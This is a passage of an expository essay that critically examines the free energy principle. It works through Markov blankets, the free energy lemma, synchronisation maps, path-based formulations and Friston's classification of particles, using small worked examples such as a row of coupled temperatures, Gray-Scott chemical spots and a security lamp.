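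Their more damaging result concerns solenoidal flow, the part of the motion that circulates along lines of equal probability. To connect the average motion to free energy, the version of the theory they examined also assumes that this flow doesn't link one group of states to another. In their weakly coupled systems, this assumption prevents active states from acting directly on external states, and sensory states from acting directly on internal ones. The states then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, with equal influence in both directions at each step. Biehl and colleagues found the same chain and questioned whether its middle links still count as senses and actions. This symmetry is a strange requirement for an organism, which takes in food and gives off waste, and whose eyes affect its muscles differently from how its muscles affect its eyes. The symmetry comes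 from the assumption about solenoidal flow, not from the Markov blanket alone.

Friston and his co-authors had by then proposed a looser form that allows circulation between external and sensory states and between internal and active ones. They suggest the eardrum, which oscillates with the air, as an example of the first, and the rhythm generators behind breathing as an example of the second. Aguilera and his co-authors knew of this version but couldn't see how to connect it to minimising free energy.

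Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket, and work out exactly when it produces one. For a bell-shaped steady state and linear motion, they start from

J = (Q − Γ) H

An entry of J gives the influence of one variable on another, and an entry of H is zero when two variables are independent given all the rest. Γ is the strength of the noise and Q describes the circulation. If Q is zero between different groups, then a zero in J between inside and outside forces a zero in H, so sparse coupling gives a blanket. Otherwise, a blanket also requires certain products of entries of Q and H to add up to zero. The row of three variables fails this condition. Its Q has an entry of −0.25 linking the outdoors to the room, even though Γ does not link them and neither directly influences the other.

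Heins and Da Costa then argue that the second condition may be easy to meet in large systems. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero, and the products are zero too unless nonzero entries fall in the same positions. If two lists of ten numbers each have three nonzero entries in random places, the chance that none of them line up is 29%. For lists of a thousand numbers, still with three nonzero entries each, it is 99%. Ramstead and colleagues go further. They discuss a "sparse coupling conjecture", which holds that every sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random system has a Markov blanket, and infer that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

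The argument from size is weaker than it looks because it concerns a typical pair of variables, while a blanket requires independence for every pair with one member inside and one outside. If 1% of the pairs fail in a system with 500 variables on each side, that is 2,500 failures. In a physical system, the entries of Q and H line up among neighbours, so the failures should cluster around the boundary, where a cell interacts with its surroundings. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems have the required locality. They also show that in nonlinear systems, circulation that depends on distant variables can produce counterexamples.

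### A test on chemical spots

Friston (2013) claimed that if short-range forces couple an ensemble of systems, "the states of remote systems must be conditionally independent". Pearson tested whether this gives individual organism-like things a Markov blanket in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026). He simulated the Gray-Scott model, in which one chemical, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming another, the substrate, while both diffuse across a surface. At suitable feed and decay rates, the activator gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. The model is a fair test because every influence in it is local and its equations are fully known.

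For each spot, Pearson averaged the activator over a core well inside the boundary and over a ring just outside it. He treated the net flow of each chemical across the boundary as the blanket. He collected 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long simulation. He then used conditional mutual information to measure how much he could still learn about the ring from the core once he had fixed the blanket. This measure is zero only when two things are independent given a third.

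Before conditioning on anything, core and ring shared 0.075 nats of information, about as much as two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.37. Conditioning on the flows raised this to 0.130 nats, because a diffusive flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Once the difference between two numbers is known, either number determines the other. Statisticians call a common effect, such as the flow here, a collider, and conditioning on it makes its causes informative about each other.

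A linear measure gave a milder result, with conditioning on the flows removing about 38% of the variance that core and ring shared. When Pearson conditioned instead on the concentrations of the two chemicals at the boundary, the shared information fell only to 0.061 nats. He checked whether crowding, the age of the spots or the method of drawing their outlines explained the remaining dependence, but none did.

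Pearson then widened the blanket to a band of the surrounding field and measured the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band. He repeated the procedure on "placebo" disks of the same size, placed where there was no spot. A spot's radius is about 21 pixels.

| Width of band | None | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
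| Placebo disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. A band about one radius thick separates a spot from what lies beyond it, which gives some support to Heins and Da Costa's expectation about local systems. But a thinner band does the same for an empty patch of the surface, which contains nothing anyone would call an organism.

The failure of the thin boundary is less conclusive. The flows were a poor candidate for a blanket, since they are effects of both sides and don't carry influence from one to the other. Pearson kept them as his main test because he didn't want to search for whichever variable gave the best answer. The boundary concentrations are a fairer choice, but he reduced the whole boundary to two numbers. Averaging the core and the ring can't create a dependence that wasn't there, as he notes, but averaging the blanket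 could, so a complete record of the boundary might screen better. The model is also deterministic, whereas Friston assumes random fluctuations. Pearson claims only that the thin boundary variables he tried don't form a blanket, and leaves open whether some other set would.

### Fixing the whole history

Pearson also tested the boundary at a single instant, and the three temperatures suggest why that matters. The room's temperature carried information about the weather because it depended on the wall's earlier temperatures. Someone with a complete record of the wall's temperature would learn nothing more about the weather from the room's temperature.

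Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, defends the principle while accepting that Aguilera's mathematics is correct and that momentary states are the wrong description for certain simple systems. He conjectures that assigning probabilities to paths through time, as Friston's later papers do, would restore the principle's generality. The resulting condition, stated in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), is that internal and external states are independent given the path of the blanket over the whole interval.

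For systems like the row of three, this follows from sparse coupling. The probability of a joint history is a product of factors, one for each variable at each moment. Some factors contain the outdoors and the wall, others the wall and the room, but none contains both the outdoors and the room. Once the wall's whole history is fixed, the product splits into a part about the outdoors and a part about the room. This requires that the noise sources be independent, and that the starting temperatures of the outdoors and the room be independent given the wall's.

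Moving to paths therefore repairs the second link for a wide class of systems, without any assumption about circulation or size. But because the independence now follows automatically from the pattern of influences, it adds no information about a system beyond that pattern. The new blanket also consists of everything the membrane has done, while a cell's membrane has only its present state. Interpreting the cell's interior as a belief given the present state of the membrane still requires the older condition or a new argument.

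### A statistical tool or a physical edge

The mathematical dispute leaves open what a blanket is. In Pearl's work, it is part of a model, not a physical boundary. A doctor might draw a network relating smoking, lung disease, coughing and fever. The blanket of "lung disease" would be the variables that, once known, make the others irrelevant to diagnosing it. If she adds a variable for X-ray results, the blanket changes even though the patient has not.

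*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) argues that the literature on the free energy principle turned a statistical tool, the Markov blanket, into a physical boundary. As Pearson puts the complaint, writers conflate a pattern of independence in a joint distribution with Friston's dynamical blanket, which also constrains how influence flows. One condition doesn't imply the other mathematically, but the objection applies even where both hold. Calling the result the edge of an organism still requires an argument that the chosen variables are the right ones, and the success of blankets in statistics doesn't supply it.

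The two ideas are easy to confuse, even for a writer who knows the difference. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a paper on product design, separates Pearl's formal property, which has no physical meaning of its own, from Friston's reading of it as the boundary of an autonomous system. Yet it defines the blanket by independence and then describes it as the places through which all causal influence must pass, which for a cup are the wall, the rim and the handle. Influences do pass through them, but whether those places make the inside statistically independent of the outside depends on how the cup exchanges heat and liquid with its surroundings. The row of three temperatures shows that they can fail to do so.

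Ramstead and his co-authors can reply that they only stipulate what counts as a "thing" and never meant to discover its boundaries. This reply defends the mathematics against Bruineberg's charge, but it also means that the mathematics can't be used to settle where a mind or an organism ends.

Raja and colleagues (2021) object that this procedure, which they call the "Markov blanket trick", is too easy. In Pearson's summary, they argue that anyone can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and redescribe its behaviour, whatever it is, as inference, which makes the claims hard to falsify. Blankets are easy to find even in a row of five variables where neighbours influence each other equally. The second, third and fourth variables are each an exact blanket between the variables to the left and those to the right, and either side can count as the inside. That gives six ways to divide the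 row into a thing and its surroundings, and the equations give no reason to prefer any of them.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja, takes its title from the logicians' joke that one person's proof is another person's refutation. Both sides can agree that if the principle is right, blankets are nearly everywhere. Ramstead and his co-authors welcome this because they want a physics of things in general. Raja and his co-authors take it as a sign that finding a blanket tells us little about the thing that has it.

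Pearson shows that the claim can be tested, and can fail, when somebody names the variables in advance, which Raja's objection would not lead one to expect. But his placebo disks support the substance of that objection. In a field with local interactions, a thick enough blanket surrounds any region, so having a blanket can't distinguish an organism from the space between organisms.

### Boundaries that move

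So far each variable has stayed in its group, but living things continually exchange material with their surroundings. A cell replaces its fats and proteins while remaining the same cell, much as a candle flame can keep its shape for hours while its gas is replaced many times a minute. If the internal states are the positions of particular molecules, those molecules will later be scattered outside, and the partition will describe a collection of molecules instead of the flame.

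One remedy is to attach the variables to places, so that they record the temperature or concentration at each point. This works for a flame on a wick in still air, but not for a forest fire or a crawling cell, because a place that is inside the fire or cell now will be outside it later. The 2013 paper requires a blanket to change slowly compared with the states it separates, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Pearson found that his spots drift only about 3% of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. But the flows across their boundaries changed more slowly than the interior and no more slowly than the exterior, so the spots may not meet the strict condition. The spots also divide, which turns one boundary into two.

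Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, offer another remedy. They give each small component of a system a label, such as internal, blanket or external, and allow the label to change over time. An internal component has to become part of the blanket before it can become external, just as a waste molecule has to pass through the membrane to leave a cell. Because the labels can change, the blanket can follow a pattern while matter passes through it. In a travelling wave, one of their examples, the water at any point only rises and falls, but the boundary moves with the crest.

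Finding such labels by brute force is infeasible because, with three labels, even twenty components allow about 3.5 billion assignments at a single moment. Beck and Ramstead instead assume that a small number of hidden large-scale variables drives the system, that these variables already have the structure of a Markov blanket, and that each component follows only one of them. Their algorithm searches for the hidden variables and labels that best account for the data. The chance of a component changing its label depends only on the large-scale blanket variables.

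This gives a workable definition of a flame or a cell as a pattern through which matter flows, and it replaces hand-drawn boundaries with ones fitted to data. But the algorithm assumes that a blanket exists, so its success on a given system shows only that a description with a blanket fits well. A description without one might fit equally well or better. This assumption could be tested by comparing the two descriptions on data used to fit neither. It could also be tested as Pearson tested his boundary, by measuring how much the inside still reveals about the outside once the boundary's state is known.

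## From a boundary to beliefs about the world

The inside and the outside of a system both depend on its boundary, so the state of one usually reveals something about the other, much as the width of a tree's rings reveals past rainfall. In the third link of his chain, Friston makes the stronger claim that an observer can read internal states as beliefs about external ones, and changes in internal states as the lowering of variational free energy. He first tried to prove this in 2013, in a result known as the free energy lemma. The proof fails, and the claim is weaker in the versions that replaced it.

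### The free energy lemma

The 2013 argument needs a belief that depends on the internal states alone. Let q(η | μ) be a probability distribution over external states η, with a different distribution for each internal state μ. An internal state of 3, for example, might stand for a bell curve with its centre at 3. With s for the sensory states and a for the active ones, the free energy is

F(s, a, μ) = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D( q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ) )

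The first term is the surprisal of the system's own states, and the second is the divergence of the belief from the correct posterior. Biehl and colleagues reconstruct the argument in six steps.

1. Start from a steady-state density and write the flow of the whole system in terms of its surprisal, f = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p).
2. Write the flow of the internal states using only the slope of the surprisal in the internal direction, f_μ = (Q − Γ) ∇_μ (−ln p(s, a, μ)), and do the same for the active states.
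3. Assert that there is a belief q(η | μ) for which F can take the place of the surprisal, so that f_μ = (Q − Γ) ∇_μ F, and likewise for the active states.
4. Compare the two expressions for the flow. They differ only by the divergence, so the divergence must have zero slope in the internal and active directions.
5. Infer that the divergence is at its minimum, and that the belief therefore equals the posterior.
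6. Conclude that the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

In general, Q allows the slope of the surprisal in one direction to drive motion in another, but the simplified flow in step 2 leaves out the terms for this. Biehl and colleagues constructed a four-variable system that has both sparse coupling and a Markov blanket, and in which those terms aren't zero. Friston's 2019 monograph restores the terms that link internal and active states, but the same system is a counterexample to that version too.

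The lemma's central claim is that a suitable belief exists (step 3). Friston's proof derives what would follow from such a belief but doesn't show that there is one. For a counterexample, suppose that the external state relaxes towards zero while the active state a pushes on it with a strength of one half, and that there are no other influences between variables. Given the active state, the external state has an average of a/4. Every change in a therefore shifts the posterior, but the belief depends only on μ, so it can't shift with the posterior. The divergence then varies with a, which contradicts the lemma.

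The lemma was supposed to cover every system that meets the conditions, including this one, whose internal state has no contact with anything and so can't be expected to hold good beliefs. The lemma also fails in less unusual cases. Biehl and colleagues show that, for linear systems whose flow has the form in step 2, it holds only if the active states carry no information about the outside beyond what the sensory states carry. An animal that pushes things around will usually not meet this condition.

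If the belief can also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma becomes trivially true, because one can choose the posterior as the belief and the divergence is zero whatever the internal states are doing. The ambiguity may have arisen because statisticians often leave the data out of their notation for q. They can do so because the data stay fixed while they improve the belief. In Friston's system the "data" are the states of the boundary, which keep changing, partly because the internal states affect them through action.

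Step 5 fails even where the lemma holds. Biehl and colleagues put the four variables in a row (external, sensory, active, internal) and let neighbours influence each other equally, with a strength of one half. The posterior for the external state is then a bell curve with its centre at s/2 and a variance of 1. For the belief they take a bell curve of the same width whose centre never moves. If the centre is at 10, the divergence is

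D = ½ (10 − s/2)²

This doesn't depend on a or μ, so its slope in those directions is zero everywhere, as the lemma requires. Yet when s is zero the divergence is 50 nats, and changing the internal states makes the belief no better or worse. Friston's inference from a zero slope to a minimum would be sound at a single point at the bottom of a valley, but here the slope is zero at every point, so no point is lower than the others. Even a true minimum needn't be zero, since the available beliefs may not include the posterior.

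Later papers tried to guarantee the simplified flow by ruling out circulation between certain groups of states, which forces the states into a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. Information about the world would then have to reach the system's internal states through its actions.

### The reply

In their reply, Friston and colleagues call Biehl's observations "interesting, some are correct and none confound the FEP". They grant that the early papers left assumptions unstated and relied on incomplete, heuristic proofs. They also now attribute the belief to the *average* internal state for a given state of the boundary, rather than to the internal state at a given moment, so that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation". They complain that Biehl overlooked this. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples to steps 3 and 5 don't apply to the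 newer version, but consider it a different proposal from the 2013 lemma. They seem right, since a claim about averages can be true of a system even if the same claim is false of its individual states.

Friston and colleagues call it "unremarkable" that the divergence can be arbitrarily large. They argue that only slopes affect the motion. If free energy exceeds surprisal by the same amount everywhere, the two have the same slopes, so a system that descends one also descends the other. They admit that nothing guarantees that the gap is constant.

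They then offer two ways to define the belief. One can stipulate that it is the posterior, which makes the inference exact but leaves the belief's mathematical form unspecified. Or one can choose a convenient form, such as a bell curve, that matches the posterior only roughly. The system's motion then follows free energy only approximately, and they conclude that a system at steady state can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". They explicitly deny that the principle states that such systems minimise variational free energy.

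The stopped clock passes the test of slopes because its error doesn't change with the internal or active states. A system could therefore count as doing approximate inference even if its belief is far from the truth. Stipulating that the belief equals the posterior rules this out, but it makes the belief accurate by definition rather than because of anything the internal states do.

### The synchronisation map

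For each boundary state b, the newer version pairs the most likely internal state with the posterior over external states. The synchronisation map takes that internal state to the posterior. It is well defined unless two boundary states have the same most likely internal state but different posteriors. In a linear system, the simplest way to guarantee this is for every boundary state to have its own most likely internal state, which requires at least as many internal variables as boundary variables. This is a mild requirement for a cell, which contains many molecules.

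In the row of three temperatures, where the outdoors (y) affects a wall (b) and the wall affects a room (x), the map takes only a few lines to compute. The average of one bell-shaped variable given another is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one, times its value:

average of y given b = (0.5 / 1.5) b = 0.333b

average of x given b = (0.875 / 1.5) b = 0.583b

Eliminating b gives the map, y = 0.571x. When the wall is 3 degrees above its usual temperature, the room is most likely 1.75 degrees above and the outdoors 1 degree above. A room at 1.75 degrees therefore "encodes" a bell curve over outdoor temperatures, centred on 1 with a variance of 0.833. The variance is the same for every wall temperature, so the room's temperature determines only the centre of the belief, and whoever does the calculation has to supply the width.

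Millidge and colleagues explain that the map lets us describe internal states in two ways, as points in a physical space and as parameters of beliefs. We can measure distance either way. Two rooms at 1 and 2 degrees differ physically by one degree, and the beliefs the map pairs with them diverge by 0.196 nats. When a room warms, an observer can correctly describe the change either as a transfer of heat or as a revision of belief.

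The room is a passive filter that only smooths the temperature of the wall, but it still "encodes" its source. The wall in this system isn't a Markov blanket, but Aguilera and colleagues show that in linear systems the map requires only suitable correlations with the boundary, not sparse coupling or a Markov blanket. The map also works in reverse. Since x = 1.75y, the outdoors encodes a belief about the room, although nothing that happens in the room affects the weather.

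Biehl and colleagues also object that the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary state, so it contains nothing about the outside that the boundary doesn't already contain. The actual internal state varies around that most likely state and is a poorer guide to the outside. In the row, the room's temperature typically differs from its most likely value by 1.17 degrees. The table compares four ways of guessing the outdoor temperature.

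| What the guesser uses | Guess | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| The actual room, read through the map | 0.571x | 1.33 |
| The actual room, used as well as possible | 0.133x | 0.97 |
| The wall | 0.333b | 0.83 |

Using the synchronisation map to estimate the outside temperature from the actual room temperature gives worse results than always guessing the average outside temperature. The map is correct for the most likely room temperature given the wall's temperature, but finding that value requires measuring the wall, and once the wall has been measured, the room's temperature is no longer needed for the estimate.

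Noise causes the gap, and a system with little internal noise would have a smaller one. Friston and colleagues also note that a theory about averages is not unusual, since neuroscientists routinely average the brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. They illustrated the idea with a simulated rod-like particle made of many smaller molecules. They looked for the pattern of motion outside the particle that varied most closely with the electrochemical states inside, and fitted a curve relating the two. They could then estimate the external motion from the internal states, with a margin of error. They were able to fit the curve because they had a record of both sides. The particle had no access to that record and did not use the curve.

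So "belief" here means roughly "a state from which a suitably informed observer could infer something". Ramstead and his co-authors, who use the word only for a probability density, would presumably accept this. Most people mean much more by it. An ordinary belief can be mistaken, but the average internal state can't be if the belief it encodes is by definition the posterior. People also act on what they believe. To show that a cell has beliefs in anything like the ordinary sense, a biologist would have to show that the cell *uses* the correlation, for instance by breaking it and finding that the cell's behaviour goes wrong as predicted. Neither the Markov blanket nor the synchronisation map establishes that the cell uses it.

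### The average of the motion and the motion of the average

Inference involves changing beliefs, so the theory also has to describe how the most likely internal state moves. According to Aguilera and colleagues, the derivations of 2019 and 2020 first relate free energy to the average flow for a given boundary state, then treat this average flow as the rate of change of the most likely state. The average flow and this rate of change are different quantities, and the row of temperatures shows how much they can differ.

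When the wall is 3 degrees above its usual temperature, the room averages 1.75 degrees above its own, so its average flow is −1.75 + 3, a warming of 1.25 degrees an hour. The outdoors averages 1 degree above its usual temperature, so the wall cools by an average of 2 degrees an hour. The most likely room temperature, measured the same way, is 0.583 times the wall's, so it falls by 1.17 degrees an hour. The two rates differ because the average flow describes how rooms behind a wall at 3 degrees change next, while the other figure compares those rooms with rooms behind slightly cooler walls.

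This row doesn't meet the principle's conditions, but a row that does gives an even stranger result. If the influences are equal in both directions, with a strength of 0.5, the wall is an exact Markov blanket. The average flows of the room and the outdoors are then zero at every wall temperature, because the most likely state for a given boundary state is already at the minimum of surprisal, where the slope is zero. The most likely temperatures still change, because the wall keeps changing. Aguilera and colleagues find the same thing in their weakly coupled systems. Under the assumption about circulation that ties the flow to free energy, the average flow of the external states is zero to first order, while the most likely external state keeps changing.

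They also simulated a system with two external variables, two internal ones, one sensory and one active, with coupling strengths set randomly to plus or minus 0.1. They tracked the most likely external state as the boundary fluctuated and compared it with a variable that always moved at the average flow. The second variable drifted away in a random walk and showed none of the first's structure, because the average flow leaves out the fluctuations and the resulting error builds up over time. The two still separated when the team cut the noise to a hundredth of its earlier level and removed the boundary's influence on the outside. In the weak-coupling analysis, the two variables agree only if there is no noise and the agent senses its surroundings without affecting them.

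They also think it helps little to say that the principle concerns only the average flow, not how the most likely state moves. In their two-variable example, the system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from that point. Predicting the system's behaviour from the average flow alone would therefore give the wrong direction.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the two quantities differ, but deny that the principle needs them to be equal. They blame the confusion on an "unfortunate notational choice" in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, which used one symbol for both. On their reading, the flow down the surprisal gradient was only ever an average. They also argue that the flows of internal and external states needn't resemble each other, even when a linear map relates them. For example,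 a linear map that turns every arrow through a right angle changes a flow toward the centre of a plane into one that circles it, though both flows are zero at the centre.

The principle then no longer depends on a false equation, but the derivation loses a step. If the most likely outdoor temperature is 0.571 times the most likely room temperature, their rates of change must have the same ratio. The average flows don't have this ratio. In the one-way row, with the wall at 3 degrees, the room is warming on average by 1.25 degrees an hour, so the map would predict that the outdoors is warming by 0.71, but it is cooling by 1. Aguilera and colleagues show that linear systems in general need a second map, between the flows, which differs from the synchronisation map. They derive one, so the missing step can be replaced, but an observer can't rely on the original map to interpret internal *changes*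 as belief updates.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also concede that the principle "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients" or whether people can merely describe them that way. Many papers in the field, by contrast, describe organisms as minimising free energy in order to survive.

Sakthivadivel, in his separate comment, suggests that linear systems are a bad test of the principle. On average, a linear system settles to a fixed point. He says that such a system matches the minimum of free energy but doesn't track a moving minimum, and that the principle is not very informative about linear systems because they "are not interesting". He expects it to be more informative about nonlinear and chaotic systems. He also objects that a few simulated runs don't represent an average. He may be right, but linear systems with Gaussian noise are the ones for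 which the theory's formulas hold exactly. If inference is trivial in those systems, the theory's defenders need to show a nonlinear system in which it isn't. Sakthivadivel proposes how that would work, but he describes his proposal as a conjecture.

### Beliefs about whole paths

The version in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* avoids several of these problems by changing what has a probability. Friston and colleagues keep the equation of motion, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, but they drop the steady state and assign probabilities to whole trajectories. The noise determines how probable a path is. If a room's flow would warm it by 1 degree an hour and it actually warms by 2, the noise must have supplied the difference, and the larger that contribution, the less probable the path. Apart from a constant, the surprisal of a path is

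½ ω · (2Γ)⁻¹ ω

where ω now stands for the noise together with its rates of change. The most probable path is the one with no noise, which the paper calls the path of least action, a term from physics.

To handle paths, the paper describes a system at each moment by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. One can reconstruct the nearby path from these, just as one can estimate where a car will be in a few seconds from its position, speed and acceleration. This depends on several assumptions.

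- The noise is smooth enough to have rates of change of every order. The idealised noise in the steady-state formulas has none, because it jumps at every instant. Friston and colleagues defend smooth noise as more realistic for biology, where the fluctuations come from other systems that themselves vary smoothly.
- The noise is bell-shaped, with statistics that don't change over time or from state to state. The noise sources of the four groups are independent.
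- The law of motion stays the same over the period in question.
- The flow is close to linear nearby. The equations ignore its higher derivatives, which is exact for a linear system but accurate for only a short time in a nonlinear one.

The new version no longer requires a tadpole's states to settle into a fixed distribution. But the last two assumptions limit the derivation to a short stretch of the tadpole's life, so it doesn't cover the weeks in which the tadpole becomes a frog.

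The new lemma holds because it defines the belief differently. Switching to velocities and accelerations would not have fixed the 2013 lemma on its own. Biehl and colleagues show that their counterexamples also apply to an earlier argument of Friston's that used the same description. In the new lemma, each path of the boundary has one most probable internal path. If different boundary paths always give different internal paths, one can define the belief that goes with an internal path as the posterior over external paths given the corresponding boundary path. The divergence is then zero, free energy equals surprisal, and the most probable internal path minimises both. Friston and colleagues call the proof "straightforward by construction".

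The new lemma is the trivial version that Biehl described, in which the belief may depend on the boundary, plus a requirement that the internal path identify the boundary path, so that it can stand in for it. Only this requirement makes the lemma nontrivial, and the paper doesn't derive it from the existence of a boundary. For nonlinear systems, the paper observes that many maps between spaces of paths have the required property, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular cell has it. A light-sensitive cell that responds at its maximum to every bright light fails the requirement, because two different bright lights produce the same internal path.

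The row of temperatures passes easily. Without noise in the room, x′ = −x + b, where x′ is the room's rate of warming. The wall's temperature is therefore b = x + x′, and one can recover its whole path from the room's. Substituting this into the wall's own equation gives

x″ + 2x′ + x = y + noise in the wall

where x″ is the rate at which the warming itself changes. Suppose the room is 2 degrees above its usual temperature and warming by 0.5 degrees an hour, and that this rate is falling by 0.2 each hour. The left side is then −0.2 + 1 + 2 = 2.8, and 2.8 degrees is the outdoor temperature plus an error from the wall. That error is large. The noise accounts for 1.0 of the wall's variance of 1.5, and the wall smooths whatever reaches it, so the noise itself must have a variance of at least 1. Taken at face value, readings like this one are therefore no better than always guessing the average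 outdoor temperature. The room's path reveals the wall's path, and somebody still has to work out the weather from that. The room remains a passive filter, and the person with the thermometer and the equations does the inferring.

The path version answers Biehl's complaint that beliefs belong to the most likely internal state and not to the actual one, provided that the random fluctuations vanish, because the actual path is then the most probable path. Friston and colleagues expect this of large systems, in which small fluctuations average out, and their stronger results about action depend on the fluctuations vanishing. For systems with appreciable noise, they use averages over many repetitions instead. For the *active* states to descend free energy along with the internal ones, they also need the outside to be independent of both, given the path of the senses alone. Direct action on the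 surroundings would normally break that condition, just as it broke the lemma of 2013.

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains what goes on inside a system or only describes it. They answer that only the boundary is observable, so one can say only that the inside "looks as if" it is inferring the outside. But biologists routinely measure the insides of cells and brains, and Friston's own illustration of averaging relied on brain recordings. An experimenter could look for a process that carries out the inference and might find one in some systems but not in others, and the lemma would hold in both cases.

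## From inference to action, and the principle's own definition of an agent

A system can have beliefs in Friston's sense without acting on them. The last two links in his chain concern action, and they require more than a boundary. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues therefore sort systems, which they call "particles" whatever their size, into kinds. They prove that one kind looks purposeful, and suggest that a narrower kind may be the right description of agents.

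### Kinds of particle

An inert particle has no active states, so nothing inside it affects the outside. A rain gauge comes close, since the weather changes the water level but the level doesn't change the weather. An active particle, such as a refrigerator or a mouse, does affect its surroundings. The inside of an inert particle can still work like a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from a stream of noisy measurements, but nobody outside could tell. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They restrict claims about minds to active particles, and say that this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. But the restriction excludes very little, because almost everything acts on its surroundings, including a stone in the sun, which warms the ground beneath it.

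A dissipative particle, such as a pollen grain in water, has noise in its own states. The grain never takes the same route twice because water molecules strike it unevenly. A conservative particle is an active particle in which the noise on the sensory, active and internal states has shrunk to nothing, so the same influences always produce the same response, though its surroundings can still be noisy. A billiard ball is approximately conservative. The term doesn't refer to saving energy. A refrigerator gives off heat all day, but it is conservative in this sense if it responds identically to identical temperatures. Friston and colleagues suggest that arguably all large objects are conservative particles.

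Conservative particles are either ordinary or strange. In an ordinary particle, the active states influence the internal states directly, while in a strange particle they do so only through the sensory states. Suppose a car's cruise control stores each speed reading and adjusts the throttle. If the throttle also sends a signal directly to the controller, the system is ordinary. If the controller receives only the speedometer reading, the system is strange, because the throttle affects the controller only by changing the car's speed.

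An engineer could also count the signal from the throttle as a second sense, which would make the first system strange too. The same choice arises for people, because the spinal cord circuits that drive the muscles also send copies of their signals back to the brain. A person is ordinary if those circuits count as active states that directly affect the brain, and strange if the copies count as sensations. The classification therefore depends partly on how someone labels the same wiring.

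For strange particles, Friston and colleagues extend the synchronisation map so that the internal path stands for a belief about the active path as well as the external one. This is what they mean by "apparent autonomy or agency". Their example is a fish that, to an onlooker, is searching for food. On their account, the fish believes only that the water happens to carry it towards food, and its muscles make the belief come true. An agent in this sense need not know that it is one, and they suggest that particles which recognise their own agency would need richer models, including beliefs about how uncertain their beliefs are.

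Strange particles are conservative by definition, so their sensory paths determine their active paths. If a particle's belief about its actions equals the correct posterior given its senses, that belief therefore has no uncertainty and can't be mistaken. People, however, can be mistaken about their own actions, as when someone is sure they locked a door and then finds it open.

To place a real system in this scheme, Friston and colleagues suggest recording the system and its surroundings, fitting rival models of the motion and comparing the fits. An experimenter could also test whether a particle is active by changing its internal states and watching for effects outside. Replaying the same sensory history many times would show how noisy the particle is, and changing its active states while holding its sensory states fixed would show whether it is ordinary or strange. But the last test requires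 measuring the internal states, which the paper describes as unmeasurable by construction. And since no real system is free of noise, someone has to set a threshold below which noise is treated as negligible.

### The expected free energy lemma

A conservative particle meets the condition under which active states lower variational free energy, although acting on the world normally breaks that condition. The particle's sensory path determines what it does, so someone who knows that path learns nothing more about the outside from the particle's behaviour. The active states then look as if they are making the particle's predictions come true, much as a thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature.

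The expected free energy lemma adds a description in terms of purpose. Let α be the joint path of the active and internal states, s the sensory path and η the external path. E[ ] is the average over the sensory and external paths given α.

1. By the rules of probability, the surprisal −ln p(α) equals E[ −ln p(η, s, α) + ln p(η, s | α) ].
2. Splitting both terms gives E[ −ln p(η, s) + ln p(η | α) ] plus E[ −ln p(α | η, s) + ln p(s | η, α) ].
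3. Without noise, the senses determine α, while α and the surroundings together determine the senses. The two parts of the second average are then equal and opposite constants, and cancel.
4. The first average remains. This is the expected free energy, G(α), and the paths that make it small are the probable ones.

It can take either of two forms:

G(α) = E[ −ln p(s) ] − E[ D( p(η | s, α) ‖ p(η | α) ) ]

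G(α) = D( p(s | α) ‖ p(s) ) + E[ −ln p(s | η, α) ]

The first form is the expected surprisal of the sensory path minus the expected information gain. Information gain is how much the senses change the belief about the surroundings. The second form is risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the sensations that go with α differ from the system's usual ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the sensations remain when both α and the surroundings are known.

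Friston and colleagues point out that if the information gain term is left out, G reduces to the expected utility of economics, and if the cost term is left out, it reduces to a statistician's rule for choosing the most informative experiment. They conclude that conservative particles look as if they seek preferred sensations while trying to find out what causes their sensations.

A security lamp shows how little this requires. Suppose that in any minute the yard is empty with probability 0.6, contains a cat with probability 0.2 and a person with probability 0.2. The lamp's sensor distinguishes all three, and the lamp lights for either a cat or a person, so it is lit with probability 0.4, which gives a surprisal of 0.916 nats. When it is lit, a cat and a person are equally likely, so the expected cost is −ln 0.2 = 1.609 and the information gain is 0.693. The difference is 0.916, as the lemma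 requires. When the lamp is dark, the cost is 0.511 and the information gain is zero.

The lemma redescribes how often the lamp lights, although it makes the lamp look as if it accepts a higher cost in exchange for information. If the senses determine the action, then p(s | α) = p(s) / p(α) for every sensory path that goes with α, so the risk is just −ln p(α), the surprisal of the action. The same is true of any other rule connecting the sensor to the bulb. If an electrician rewired the lamp to light only when the yard is empty, the figures for "lit" and "dark" would be exchanged.

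Friston and colleagues draw a parallel between their own work and the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. In their summary, for any behaviour and any preferences, there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. Describing something as an optimal decision-maker is therefore no evidence that it makes decisions.

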